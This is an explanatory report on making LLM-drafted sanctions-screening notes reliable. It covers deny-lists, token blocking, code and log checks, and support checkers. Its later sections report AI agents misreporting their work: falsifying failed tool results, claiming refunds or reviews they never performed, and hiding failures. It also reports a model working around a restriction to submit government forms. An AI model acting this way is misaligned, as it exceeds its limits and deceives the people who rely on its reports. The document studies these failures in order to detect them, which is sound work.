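Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text, including the ban, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score in both groups, but by more where the ban failed (12.4, against 9.7 where it held, on the model's internal scoring scale). Attention lowered the word's score, but by less where the ban failed (0.8 against 1.2).

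To test whether the late layers cause the difference, Rana replaced their internal state with the state from a run without the ban. The forbidden word's probability rose by up to 0.38 where the ban had worked and fell by up to 0.15 where it had failed. Doing the same in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the late layers carry the effect of the ban in this model.

A popular explanation for such failures is priming, in which naming a word makes the model more likely to say it. Rana found a limited role for it. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures the ban lowered the probability noticeably, though not enough, and in the remaining 33% it changed little. Rana also tested a supposed sign of priming, in which the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This occurred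 in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The paper's first version made no comparison with successes. Rana later corrected this and several other errors and reran every experiment.

Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, give priming a larger role. When they placed distractor text after an instruction not to mention something, the forbidden concept rebounded immediately, and more strongly if the distractor was longer or related in meaning. They trace the effect to attention in the middle layers, whereas Rana locates the failure in later layers. The two studies used different measures, so their findings may conflict less than they seem to. A sanctions prompt that puts the ban first, followed by long records about names and identities, resembles the condition in which Mann and colleagues found a stronger rebound.

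*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) fits Rana's account better. Most of the models in that study were almost always right on positive prompts but much less accurate on negated ones. The negation did shift their internal preference between the two candidate answers, but often by too little to change the answer.

A bank shouldn't apply Rana's rates directly to its own system, because they come from single-word answers by one model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than most commercial systems. Many of the prompts also left the model with no good alternative to the banned word. For example, the capital of France has no other one-word name. A sanctions note can easily do without "confirmed match", which should make the ban easier to follow, but a longer text also gives the model more chances to break it.

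### Blocking tokens during generation

A builder who controls the software that runs the model can make some words impossible to produce. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

To block a token, the software sets its score to minus infinity. This makes the token's probability zero, and the remaining tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

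Blocking a word raises the probabilities of the remaining words in proportion, which can make another unsupported claim the most likely output. Suppose the invented assistant has just written "Result:" and its next word is "confirmed" with a probability of 80%, "likely" with 12%, "unclear" with 3% and something else with 5%. If the software blocks "confirmed", the other probabilities each grow fivefold, so "likely" rises to 60% and "unclear" to only 15%. The bank will then most often get "likely match", which a surname, an initial and a birth year don't support either.

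Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, compared blocking with prompting in the party game Taboo. A player describes a target word without using certain related words, and someone else has to guess it. They used 194 cards from an Italian edition to test two openly available models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running the latter both with and without reasoning. The prompt forbade each card's listed words and any words that shared a root with them.

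They also tried two kinds of blocking. In the first, the software worked out the roots of the forbidden words in advance and blocked every token that overlapped with them. In the second, the software checked each word as soon as the model completed it. If the word was forbidden, the software went back to the start of the word, blocked its first token, and let the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that obeyed the rules of the game.

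| Model | No list | List in prompt | Tokens blocked in advance | Words checked on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

Prompting worked better here than in Rana's test, perhaps because there are many ways to write a 30-word description without using a forbidden word. Reasoning raised compliance under prompting from 72.2% to 97.4%. This suggests that a bank should let its model reason before writing the note, although reasoning can also introduce unsupported statements, as the summarisation results showed.

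Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word itself, which blocking couldn't prevent because the word wasn't on the list. Candussio and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models to avoid it, to see what would happen. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 12.9% of descriptions when it had no list, 3.1% when the list was in the prompt and 17.5% under either kind of blocking.

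Blocking in advance can also remove far too much. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Because the phrase contains the everyday words "per" and "la", the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and parts of unrelated words. The invented bank would have the same trouble with "is the same person", since all four words are ordinary. Blocking "confirmed" would rule out "the customer confirmed her address", and blocking "match" would rule out "the passport numbers do not match". Checking completed words avoids some of this, but to forbid a phrase the software has to compare several words at a time.

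Forcing a model to word around a blocked phrase can damage the text in other ways. About 6% of the descriptions written under blocking switched to another language. For "semolino" (semolina), Gemma wrote a fluent description of a small, salty drop of liquid, like a tear. In a sanctions note, a fluent but irrelevant sentence like that could be worse than the blocked phrase.

### What people could still guess

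Eight people tried to guess the target words from the models' descriptions. They succeeded with 23% of the descriptions written under a prompted ban and 38% of those written under blocking. The difference is uncertain because there were only about 160 descriptions in all. But the descriptions written under blocking were still meaningful, and Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking led the models to use less obvious and more precise paraphrases.

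Human players did much better. Other participants guessed the target from 85% of the descriptions that people wrote carefully and 95% of the spontaneous ones. A skilled speaker can convey almost any idea without using a particular set of words.

The same skill lets a model get around the bank's deny-list. A model that may not write "is the same person" can write "the customer and the listed individual are one and the same", and an analyst will understand it just as well. The comparison is limited because the Taboo prompt asked the models to convey the hidden word, while a deny-list doesn't ask for a match. But the rest of the bank's prompt might ask for one, if its question presupposes a match. In that case, banning three phrases only leads the model to assert the match in other words.

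Research on models' internal states also supports this. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared how well a concept could be recovered from a model's internal state when the text mentioned it, when the model was instructed to suppress it, and when it was absent. Recovery was best after a mention, but the suppressed concept was still far easier to recover than the absent one. A model told not to report a match apparently still retains the idea and could express it in other words.

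### Negative instructions on 2026 models

Newer and larger models might obey a ban more reliably, but the evidence so far is mixed, and much of it concerns related tasks. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same requirement in several wordings. In the main test, an answer had to contain exactly N words. The table shows the percentage of answers that met the requirement for three of the stronger models. Two of these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came out in April and May 2026.

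| Wording | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 82.3 | 62.7 | 58.3 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 78.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 79.0 | 43.0 | 41.7 |
| "Use no word count except N" | 24.0 | 32.3 | 41.7 |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 35.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 |

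(The last two rows come from separate runs, in which the first wording scored within five points of the figures shown.)

A plain "do not" made little difference to these three models, and two of them did slightly better with it. More contorted exclusions made performance much worse. But Opus 4.8 also fell to 35.7% on the last wording, which contains no negation, so length and the position of the number in the sentence seem to matter as well. Human readers nearly always took the wordings they judged to mean exactly N words, so ambiguity doesn't explain the gaps. Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, and reasoning might narrow the gaps.

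They also required models to use a given keyword exactly once. Averaged over six models, compliance was 77.4% when the instruction was worded positively, 55.3% when it was worded as a prohibition, and 44.3% when it was worded as something to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, while the older GPT-4o mini dropped from 70.3% to 12.3% and then 9.3%. Models typically failed by leaving the word out altogether, which is the opposite of what priming would produce. This suggests that if the bank's prompt forbids "match" except in the comparison of fields, some models may drop the permitted use too.

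For strictly formatted data, however, the avoidance wording did best, at 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive one. Zhan and colleagues therefore reject any general rule that negative wording is worse. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also supports positive wording, as models appeared to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". Models followed over 99% of the coding rules that matched their usual behavior, and compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that went against it. The study didn't directly test whether rewriting a ban as a list of steps would help. The bank therefore has reason to try the positive instruction first, keep it short, and test both versions on the model it intends to use.

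A ban can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a policy file with eight formatting rules at the start of a scripted debugging session. Mistral Large 3 followed the rule "never use bullet points" in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 20% at the twenty-fifth. It always included a required incident number throughout that period.

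Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist, but some of the detailed results don't fit that pattern. At the twenty-fifth turn, Mistral Large 3 still avoided the word "however" every time, while Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag. Gemma 4 31B broke none of the rules in this condition. Bullet points are a strong habit in technical answers, so the fading may depend on how strongly the model tends to do the forbidden thing, as in Rana's semantic pressure. All eight rules concerned format, and nobody yet knows whether a ban on identity claims fades at a similar rate. The invented bank can avoid most of the problem by starting a new conversation for each comparison.

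A model's ability to repeat a rule is weak evidence that it will follow it, so asking it to repeat the rule is not a useful test. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measured how often models could state a constraint and still broke it when the user pressed them over several turns. With Claude Opus as the judge, the rate was 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates were 98.7% and 53.9%. The two judges' results differ too much to take either set at face value, but both support the same conclusion.

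### Disobedience and omission

A deny-list can fail because the model breaks it. Rana's 44%, the fading bullet-point rule and the drop from one wording to another are all examples. In a more consequential case, from Anthropic's October report on its own tests, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in that report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A bank creates that situation when it demands a verdict and forbids every phrase for one. The prompt should always leave the model a permitted way to finish, such as the abstention in the inventory.

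The other failure is omission, where the model obeys an incomplete list. Anthropic wrote in its report, in a passage that The Pulse of NH quotes, that the instructions did not rule out form submissions. If that is correct, the Philadelphia tip was a failure of this kind. The invented bank's deny-list is also incomplete. It forbids three ways of asserting a match but none of denying one, so the model may still write an unsupported "no match".

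A builder can close such gaps by forbidding a whole category, for example "make no statement about identity". This also covers paraphrases that a ban on a specific phrase would miss. Rana proposes category-level bans too, because they don't name the forbidden word, but hasn't tested them. The drawback is that the model has to determine what falls in the category, which is harder than recognising a specific phrase. Some models might treat "the surname and birth year agree" as a statement about identity and refuse to write it.

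Counting forbidden phrases will therefore overstate how well a ban works. Suppose that, without a ban, the invented assistant writes "confirmed match" without support in 2,000 of its 20,000 drafts a year. The bank adds the ban, and the phrase then appears in only 200 drafts. If 600 of the other 1,800 drafts now make the same claim in different words, 800 drafts still contain an unsupported identification. The phrase count has fallen by 90%, but unsupported identifications have fallen by only 60%.

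*DUET* (2026) describes a benchmark for business prohibitions that tests for direct violations, tries paraphrased requests and checks whether the model still answers legitimate ones. The bank could build a small version from its own records, with some prompts to elicit the forbidden phrases, some to elicit the same verdict in different words, and some to request the ordinary field comparisons that the model should provide.

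Scoring needs some care because a model can use forbidden text while refusing the task or restating the rule. In a forbidden-letter test in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), 50 of GPT-5.5's 58 failures were refusals in which the letter appeared only because the model was explaining that it couldn't do the task. Of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, 72 were genuine attempts that broke the rule and 46 came from restating it. A bank that searches its drafts for "confirmed match" would likewise count "I cannot call this a confirmed match" as a violation.

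A deny-list is still worth having for phrases that the model often produces. It takes one sentence, and in both Rana's test and the Taboo study it removed a large share of the words it named. Writing it also makes the bank decide which phrases its staff and software treat as final. A program can then scan the finished draft for the same phrases and, unlike the model, will apply the list every time.

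## Checking the draft in code against records and logs

A phrase scan is the simplest check that ordinary code can run on a finished draft. Code can also parse the draft as data, look up the records it cites and search the logs for the actions it reports. These checks don't need a second model, and they always give the same result for the same draft and records.

### A structured answer with permitted values

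Code can't easily check a paragraph, so the builder first asks the model for an answer in which every value has a named field. At the invented bank, the answer could contain a status, the number and name of the list entry, the values compared, any actions taken and a short note for the analyst. A program called a parser reads the answer and rejects it if the format is broken or a field is missing.

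The schema, the formal description of these fields, should also list the permitted values of the status. Under the bank's claim inventory, only a named analyst may enter "match" or "no match". The model may therefore use only three values: "possible" when no complete field conflicts, "conflict" when one does, and "unreadable" when a record is damaged. The schema check rejects any answer with the status "confirmed", so a program that freezes accounts on that word never receives it from the model.

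Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, show what can happen when a schema lacks such a list. An argument graph represents an argument as statements linked by support or attack. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the correct structure of 112 short texts and had it fill in further details. Three fields had fixed lists of permitted values, and the model always kept to them. A fourth field, for the type of reasoning, accepted any text, with an informal instruction to use a standard set of names. The model departed from that set in 24 of the 112 graphs, and the validator could not detect this because it had no list to check against. Naming a type of reasoning may also be harder than filling in the other fields, so the missing list may not explain the whole difference.

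### Four drafts and a phrase scan

The bank's phrase scan searches for the three phrases on its deny-list: "confirmed match", "positively identified" and "is the same person". The table shows the scan's results on four invented drafts about Ana Costa.

| Draft | Asserts identity | Phrase scan |
|---|---|---|
| "Confirmed match" | Yes | Caught |
| "This is not a confirmed match" | No | False alarm |
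| "There is no doubt that she is the person listed" | Yes | Missed |
| Status "possible", with the note "Ana Costa is the individual named in the entry" | Yes | Missed |

Each patch the builder makes to the scan creates new errors. An exception for "not" would clear the second draft but also let through "I see no reason not to call this a confirmed match". Adding "no doubt" to the list would catch the third draft but also flag "There is no doubt that the entry is incomplete".

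A parser would reject the first three drafts because a bare sentence isn't a structured answer. But the model could put any of those sentences in the note field, as it did in the fourth draft, which passes both the status check and the phrase scan. The fourth draft is also the most awkward, because the bank's software would act on the status "possible" while the analyst would read in the note that Ana Costa is on the list.

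Record checks use the two records to determine which claims a draft can make. "Confirmed match" would fail even if the deny-list were empty, because the records contain no identifying evidence and the case log contains no analyst's decision. The second draft passes the check against the same log because nobody has confirmed a match.

The third and fourth drafts need a change of design, because a record check can't recognise every way of asserting identity in prose. The bank can discard the model's note and have code write one from the checked fields. The analyst then reads the result of the comparison, whatever the model wrote. In outline, the program is:

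```
answer = parse(draft)
require answer.status in {"possible", "conflict", "unreadable"}
scan answer.note for deny-list phrases

entry = sanctions_list.find(answer.entry_number)
require entry exists and belongs to this case
require answer.entry_name == entry.name

for field in {surname, first_name, birth_year, passport}:
    require answer[field].customer == customer[field]
    require answer[field].listed == entry[field]
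    result[field] = compare(customer[field], entry[field])
require answer.status == status_from(result)

for quotation in answer.quotations:
    require quotation.text in document(quotation.source)
for action in answer.actions_done:
    require log has a successful entry for action

note = write_note(result)
```

Here `require` stops the draft if a condition is false, and `compare` returns "agree", "conflict" or "missing". If the sanctions list is offline, the program should also stop, because a search that couldn't run is not evidence that an entry doesn't exist.

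When both records are already split into fields, this program does the whole comparison, and the bank hardly needs a model. A model becomes useful when the list entry is a paragraph about someone's aliases, businesses and travel. The model can extract the values, and code can check that each one appears in the paragraph.

### Checking an identifier with its label

A language model can easily write a correctly formatted reference number that belongs to nothing or to the wrong thing. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails*, the documentation for a tool that validates scientific data, addresses this problem in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. Each term in the catalogue has a number and a name, such as GO:0005515 and "protein binding".

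The validator requires the model to supply both the number and the name. It then checks that the number exists, that the term is of the kind the field allows, and that the name is the official one for that number. In one of LinkML's examples, a model gives GO:9999999, and looking up the number exposes the error. In another, the model gives GO:0005515 with the name "DNA binding". The number and the name both exist, so each would pass a check on its own. Comparing them shows that at least one is wrong.

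Checking an entry's number and name together can catch far more errors than checking only that the number exists. Suppose a sanctions list has 10,000 possible entry numbers, 9,000 of them in use, and six entries read "A. Costa". If the model should cite one of those six but writes a wrong number at random, there is a 90% chance that the number belongs to a real entry, so checking that it exists catches only one error in ten. The chance that it belongs to one of the other five A. Costa entries is about 1 in 2,000, so checking the name as well catches almost every such error.

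Real errors are less random. A model might copy both the number and the name from a neighbouring entry for a different A. Costa, and the two would match. The program above therefore also requires the entry to belong to the case. LinkML claims that paired checks reduce hallucinations dramatically but gives no measurements. The benefit will depend on how often a model gets both parts wrong together.

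The name check also catches cases where a model fills in a missing first name. If the entry reads "A. Costa" and the draft gives the listed name as "Ana Costa", the two strings differ and the check stops the draft. In the *Concord* case, a citation had the right link but the wrong title and authors. A program might have caught the error by fetching the title from the linked page and comparing it with the one in the filing.

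LinkML recommends returning errors to the model so it can try again, but its sample error message includes the expected name. A model could therefore correct the name without rechecking the number, and the new pair would pass the check even if it were the wrong term for the gene. A safer message would report only that the number and name disagree.

### Quotations, dates and verdicts

Code can check a quotation by searching the cited document for its exact words, after standardizing spacing and quotation marks. Dates need a common format before code compares them. A birth date of 03/04/1984 could be in March or April, so the program should treat it as ambiguous unless the source states the order of day and month. Passport numbers are simpler because code can compare them character by character, which avoids the errors that models make when they read text in tokens.

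A quotation may be correct but irrelevant to the verdict it accompanies. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a partial safeguard in a fact-checking agent, a model that splits an article into claims, searches the web and gives each claim a verdict. Code requires every source to have a web address, a non-empty snippet and a label ("supports", "refutes", "partial" or "other"). If the agent gives the verdict "refuted" but none of its sources is labeled "refutes", the code changes the verdict to "insufficient". This prevents the agent from reporting that a claim is false merely because it found no support for it.

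At the bank, the equivalent rule would change "conflict" to "possible" unless at least one complete field differs. A missing passport number is no evidence that Ana Costa isn't the listed person. The bank should also apply a similar rule to matches. Huang and colleagues' published code downgrades only "refuted", so a "supported" verdict without a supporting source would pass this check.

Their rule also relies on labels that the model assigns, so a model that labels an irrelevant passage "refutes" will satisfy it. The agent is told to copy snippets word for word, but the published check tests only that a snippet isn't empty. An organisation that holds the source document can also search it for the snippet.

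Another gate in the same program checks for omissions. Before the model's results come in, code searches the article for email addresses and phone numbers. It then adds any email address the model left out to the results and marks it "unverifiable". The bank's program similarly goes through all four fields, so a conflict isn't missed if the model leaves it out of its answer.

### Numbers that someone has to calculate

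A draft may contain a calculated number that appears nowhere in the source. The simplest case at the bank is a note that "two of the four fields agree", which code can check by counting. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which models answer numerical questions about company accounts. Its system lets a model propose what to calculate but takes the values and the formula from other sources.

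Public companies in the United States file accounts in XBRL, a format that tags each figure with its meaning, period and unit. VeriFin treats the answer under test as unproven. A planning model reads the question and proposes the quantity, the period, the unit and the formula. Code then looks for each value among the tagged figures. The formula must come from the question, the company's own table of how its totals add up, a registry of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing. If code can't establish a value or formula, VeriFin abstains. Otherwise Z3, a program that decides whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold, tests whether

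|v̂ − v| ≤ τ

where v̂ is the result of the formula, v is the model's answer, and τ is half of the last digit reported. In one example, Apple's operating expenses for 2025 are the sum of 34,550 and 27,601, or 62,151 million dollars. Here τ is 0.5 million, so an answer of 62,151 million passes, and one of 62,511 million, with two digits swapped, would fail.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. None of the accepted answers they could score was wrong. The largest gain was on answers from Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, to 600 questions from the XBRLFiling set. VeriFin's exact check accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. This result is unusual because stricter checks tend to reject more correct answers too.

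With a stronger answering model, the cost of caution is easier to see. The table gives the results for answers from GPT-5.5.

| Question set | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 28 | 80 | 0 | 31 |

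XBRLFiling suits VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built the XBRLFiling questions from the tables of totals that VeriFin uses to find formulas. On the other two sets, VeriFin abstained on 20% to 30% of the questions. Nineteen of the registry's 59 metric definitions are specific to FinanceBench, so a new set of questions might produce more abstentions. The zeros are less certain where the samples are small. For Qwen2.5-7B on FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten answers whose correctness was known, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 69.2% to 100%.

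Some of the wrongful rejections came from errors in the plan. In one case, VeriFin did the arithmetic correctly but checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. At the bank, an exact comparison of birth years would be just as useless if the program had loaded another customer's record.

### Why code should do the exact checks

Instead of writing these checks in code, a builder could ask a second model to review each draft for missing fields and wrong references. Bąba and Chudziak tested this approach on the 112 correct argument graphs and 404 defective versions of them. They made each defective version by removing a required field, repeating an identifier, adding a link to an item that didn't exist, or making statements support one another in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times.

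The reviewer caught every repeated identifier and broken link, 97% of the circles, and 93% of the missing fields in all three runs. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. On seven correct graphs, its verdict changed between runs although the input was identical. A review took a median of 2,758 milliseconds, compared with about one millisecond for the code.

The code's perfect score isn't an experimental finding, because the defects were violations of the rules that the code enforces. The evidence for using code is the reviewer's false alarms and inconsistency. Bąba and Chudziak found that the reviewer raised more false alarms on graphs with exceptions (13.8%, against 5.6% on the others), because it sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. At the overall false-alarm rate, a reviewer at the invented bank could send back almost 2,000 correct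 notes a year, and running it again might give different results.

These figures come from one model and small graphs of three to ten items, so the rates may not carry over to sanctions notes, but the principle probably does. When a rule can settle a question exactly, a model can at best match the code, and it takes longer. Code can also contain mistakes, and Bąba and Chudziak point out that even mature proof-checking programs have accepted invalid mathematical proofs. But a builder can reproduce such a mistake, fix it and rerun every old case.

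### Actions reported as done

The last check in the program requires a log entry for every action that the draft reports as complete. The program needs this check because models sometimes report results that their tools, the outside programs they can call, never returned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats a finding from the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 that, in difficult tasks, the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that failed or responded unexpectedly. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 describes honesty in this kind of work as "markedly improved", with the model much less likely to leave flawed code unreported.

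Other developers' models have the same fault. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that agents facing obstacles may hide their failures and claim operations they never performed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured the problem in simulated customer service, where a program could compare the final state of the database with what the task required. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. In 616 of those failures, the agent claimed success in its closing message. One airline agent reported a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

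False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checking helps, though one such setting can't establish the cause. Advani also asked five models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. In the best case, a judge had about a 65% chance of rating a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, whereas the result of a database lookup doesn't depend on how the agent words its message.

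A log of opened files would show whether an agent skipped any it was required to read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 user reports of agent failures, or 10.3% of the total, involved false accounts of what the agent had done. These figures count complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

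#### What the tool returns

A tool's reply can make a false report much more likely. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as account balances and made sure the tool never returned a usable one. With a typical prompt, 14.1% of 688 responses presented an unsupported value as the answer or gave a false reason for declining. When the tool's reply had an error status, none did. When the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", 45.3% did. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise found that the type of fault affected an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model did.

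A builder can check each tool's reply before the model sees it. If the status is "ok" but the value is empty, redacted or in the wrong format, code can change the status to "error". Sethi and colleagues cut the rate of false responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding a sentence to the prompt that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `FAILED` before answering. Code can then find this line with a simple text search. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also reports fewer unsupported claims under a policy of structured evidence reporting.

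Sometimes the software around the model causes the fault. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), commercial models produced 469 wrong answers before any tool had run. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and its final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the tool. A log check would have stopped all 469, because the log would have contained no tool call.

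#### Where to look for proof

Before checking a log, the program has to find the model's claims that an action was completed. A field such as `actions_done` makes this easy, but the model may also mention an action in its prose. Advani searched closing messages for wording such as "successfully" and "has been" followed by a verb, and for admissions of failure. The resulting labels agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages. That sample left out the 361 failures that the search couldn't classify, so the method would probably do worse on everything an agent writes. It works best as a backup that triggers a log check.

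The program also has to check the right source. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that an action can take effect even when the tool returns an error. If a request to freeze an account times out, the account may be frozen anyway. The bank should read the account's current state from its system of record before it reports a failure or repeats the request. In that study, checking the state first made agents more reliable without any change to the model.

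Records that the agent created are poor evidence. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent never verified a flight booking but added both flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed". A program that checked the calendar would have found apparent proof of the booking, so the right place to check was the airline's reservation system.

### When every field agrees

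Suppose the invented assistant's answer about Ana Costa passes every check, and the model then adds "so the customer is the listed person". Code has verified everything before "so", but it has no record to check the conclusion against.

The same gap appears in claims about rules and actions. A draft may quote a real clause that applies only to business accounts and use it to justify freezing a personal one. The quotation check will pass, and a log check after the freeze will correctly find that the account is frozen, but neither check tests whether the clause allowed the freeze.

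The bank can close part of this gap by deciding in advance what evidence is sufficient. If its rules accept a matching passport number as proof of identity, code can apply that rule exactly, though it won't catch a clerk's error in the list entry. The bank can't write such a rule for every sentence a model might base on a policy or a long description of a person. For the rest, someone, or another model, has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the sentence.

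## Checking support with a second model

For claims that no fixed rule can settle, a builder can use a support checker, a second model that assesses whether the evidence it is given supports a claim. A good checker rejects an unsupported claim even if the claim happens to be true.

### Splitting the draft into claims

To check a draft, a program splits it into separate claims, finds the evidence for each one, uses the checker to test whether that evidence supports the claim, and combines the results into a decision about the whole draft.

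Suppose the invented list entry "A. Costa, born 1984" comes with a notice that describes this person as a director of Norte Shipping until 2019. The bank's assistant reads the notice, the customer record and the bank's policy on freezing accounts, and drafts three sentences:

> Ana Costa and the listed person were both born in 1984. She was a director of Norte Shipping until 2019. Because the surname and birth year match, bank policy allows a freeze.

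The opening sentence makes two claims, one about each person, and each needs to be checked against a different record. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) calls the smallest statements that can be checked separately atomic claims. One of its examples is a sentence that advises the reader to call a provider, says that a charge may be reversible, and says that other users disputed theirs successfully. The evidence might support any one of those claims without supporting the others.

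Once the program takes the sentence about Norte Shipping out of the draft, nobody can check "She was a director" without knowing who "she" is, so the splitter has to rewrite it to stand alone. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes this step, called decontextualization, as clarifying any context that may obscure what a claim means. The splitter could write "The listed person was a director of Norte Shipping", which the notice supports and the checker passes, or "Ana Costa was a director of Norte Shipping", which nothing in the file supports. An analyst reading the draft would probably take "she" to mean Ana Costa and treat the sentence as strong evidence of a match, but the checker may have approved a statement about someone else.

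A splitter therefore needs a way to reject a sentence that can't stand alone. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows the answer "Cannot be decontextualized" in this case. The bank could treat that answer as a failed check and send the draft back with an instruction to name the person.

The check on the policy sentence can go wrong at the search step. Suppose clause 4 of the invented policy allows a freeze when the surname and birth year agree, and clause 5 excludes list entries that give only an initial. If the search finds only clause 4, the checker will correctly mark the claim as supported by the text it received. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls evidence an "undercutter" if it supports a claim on its own but no longer does once the missing conditions are added. The table shows how the same draft can pass or fail.

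| Claim after splitting | Evidence given to the checker | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Costa was born in 1984 | Customer record | Yes |
| The listed person was born in 1984 | List entry | Yes |
| The listed person was a director of Norte Shipping until 2019 | Notice | Yes |
| Ana Costa was a director of Norte Shipping until 2019 | Notice and customer record | No |
| Bank policy allows a freeze in this case | Clause 4 | Yes |
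| Bank policy allows a freeze in this case | Clauses 4 and 5 | No |

Combining scores can also hide an unsupported claim. When a checker scores several passages separately, a common rule keeps the highest score. The policy claim would then pass on clause 4 alone, even if the search had also found clause 5, so the builder should give the checker both clauses as one passage. When combining scores for different claims, the program should use the lowest. If four claims score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.05, the average of 0.74 looks acceptable even though the last claim almost certainly lacks support.

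### How finely to split

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) points out that splitting and decontextualization conflict, because splitting isolates single facts and restoring context adds other facts back. "Ana Costa, a customer born in 1984, was a director of Norte Shipping" can be understood on its own, but it contains at least three facts, and the checker can't tell which one to judge. The paper's method gives the checker the short claim and its context separately. The paper also compares several combinations of splitting, decontextualization and checking, and finds that the choice affects the factuality scores.

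Splitting claims into parts before checking them helps most when a long text contains one wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson's fact-checking system, GauntletScore, works this way. On one set of news summaries, it correctly judged 15 that one of its component models got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time. But on claims from Wikipedia, it confirmed only 71% of the supported ones, while the same component model alone confirmed 88%. In a sample of its errors on these claims, it mostly rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

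However finely a program splits a draft, it can only check claims that are in it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested model judges on clinical notes, some with added errors and some with omissions. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added errors but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two methods that turned each possible omission into something to look for outperformed the ordinary judges, but they detected just 24.6% and 36.9% of the omissions, with false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. If the bank's draft leaves out a conflicting passport number, the support checker has nothing to reject, so the program that compares all four fields in code has to catch that.

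### Four designs

Builders can choose between four main designs of support checker, which differ in what they take in and return.

| Design | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained checker | A document and a claim | The probability that the document supports the claim |
| General model as judge | A written instruction, the evidence and one or more claims | Text, such as a label and an explanation |
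| Decision model | The evidence, the claim, a question and a list of permitted answers | One of those answers, with a probability for each |
| Panel | The same evidence and claim, given to several models | One verdict from a vote or a formula |

#### Small trained checkers

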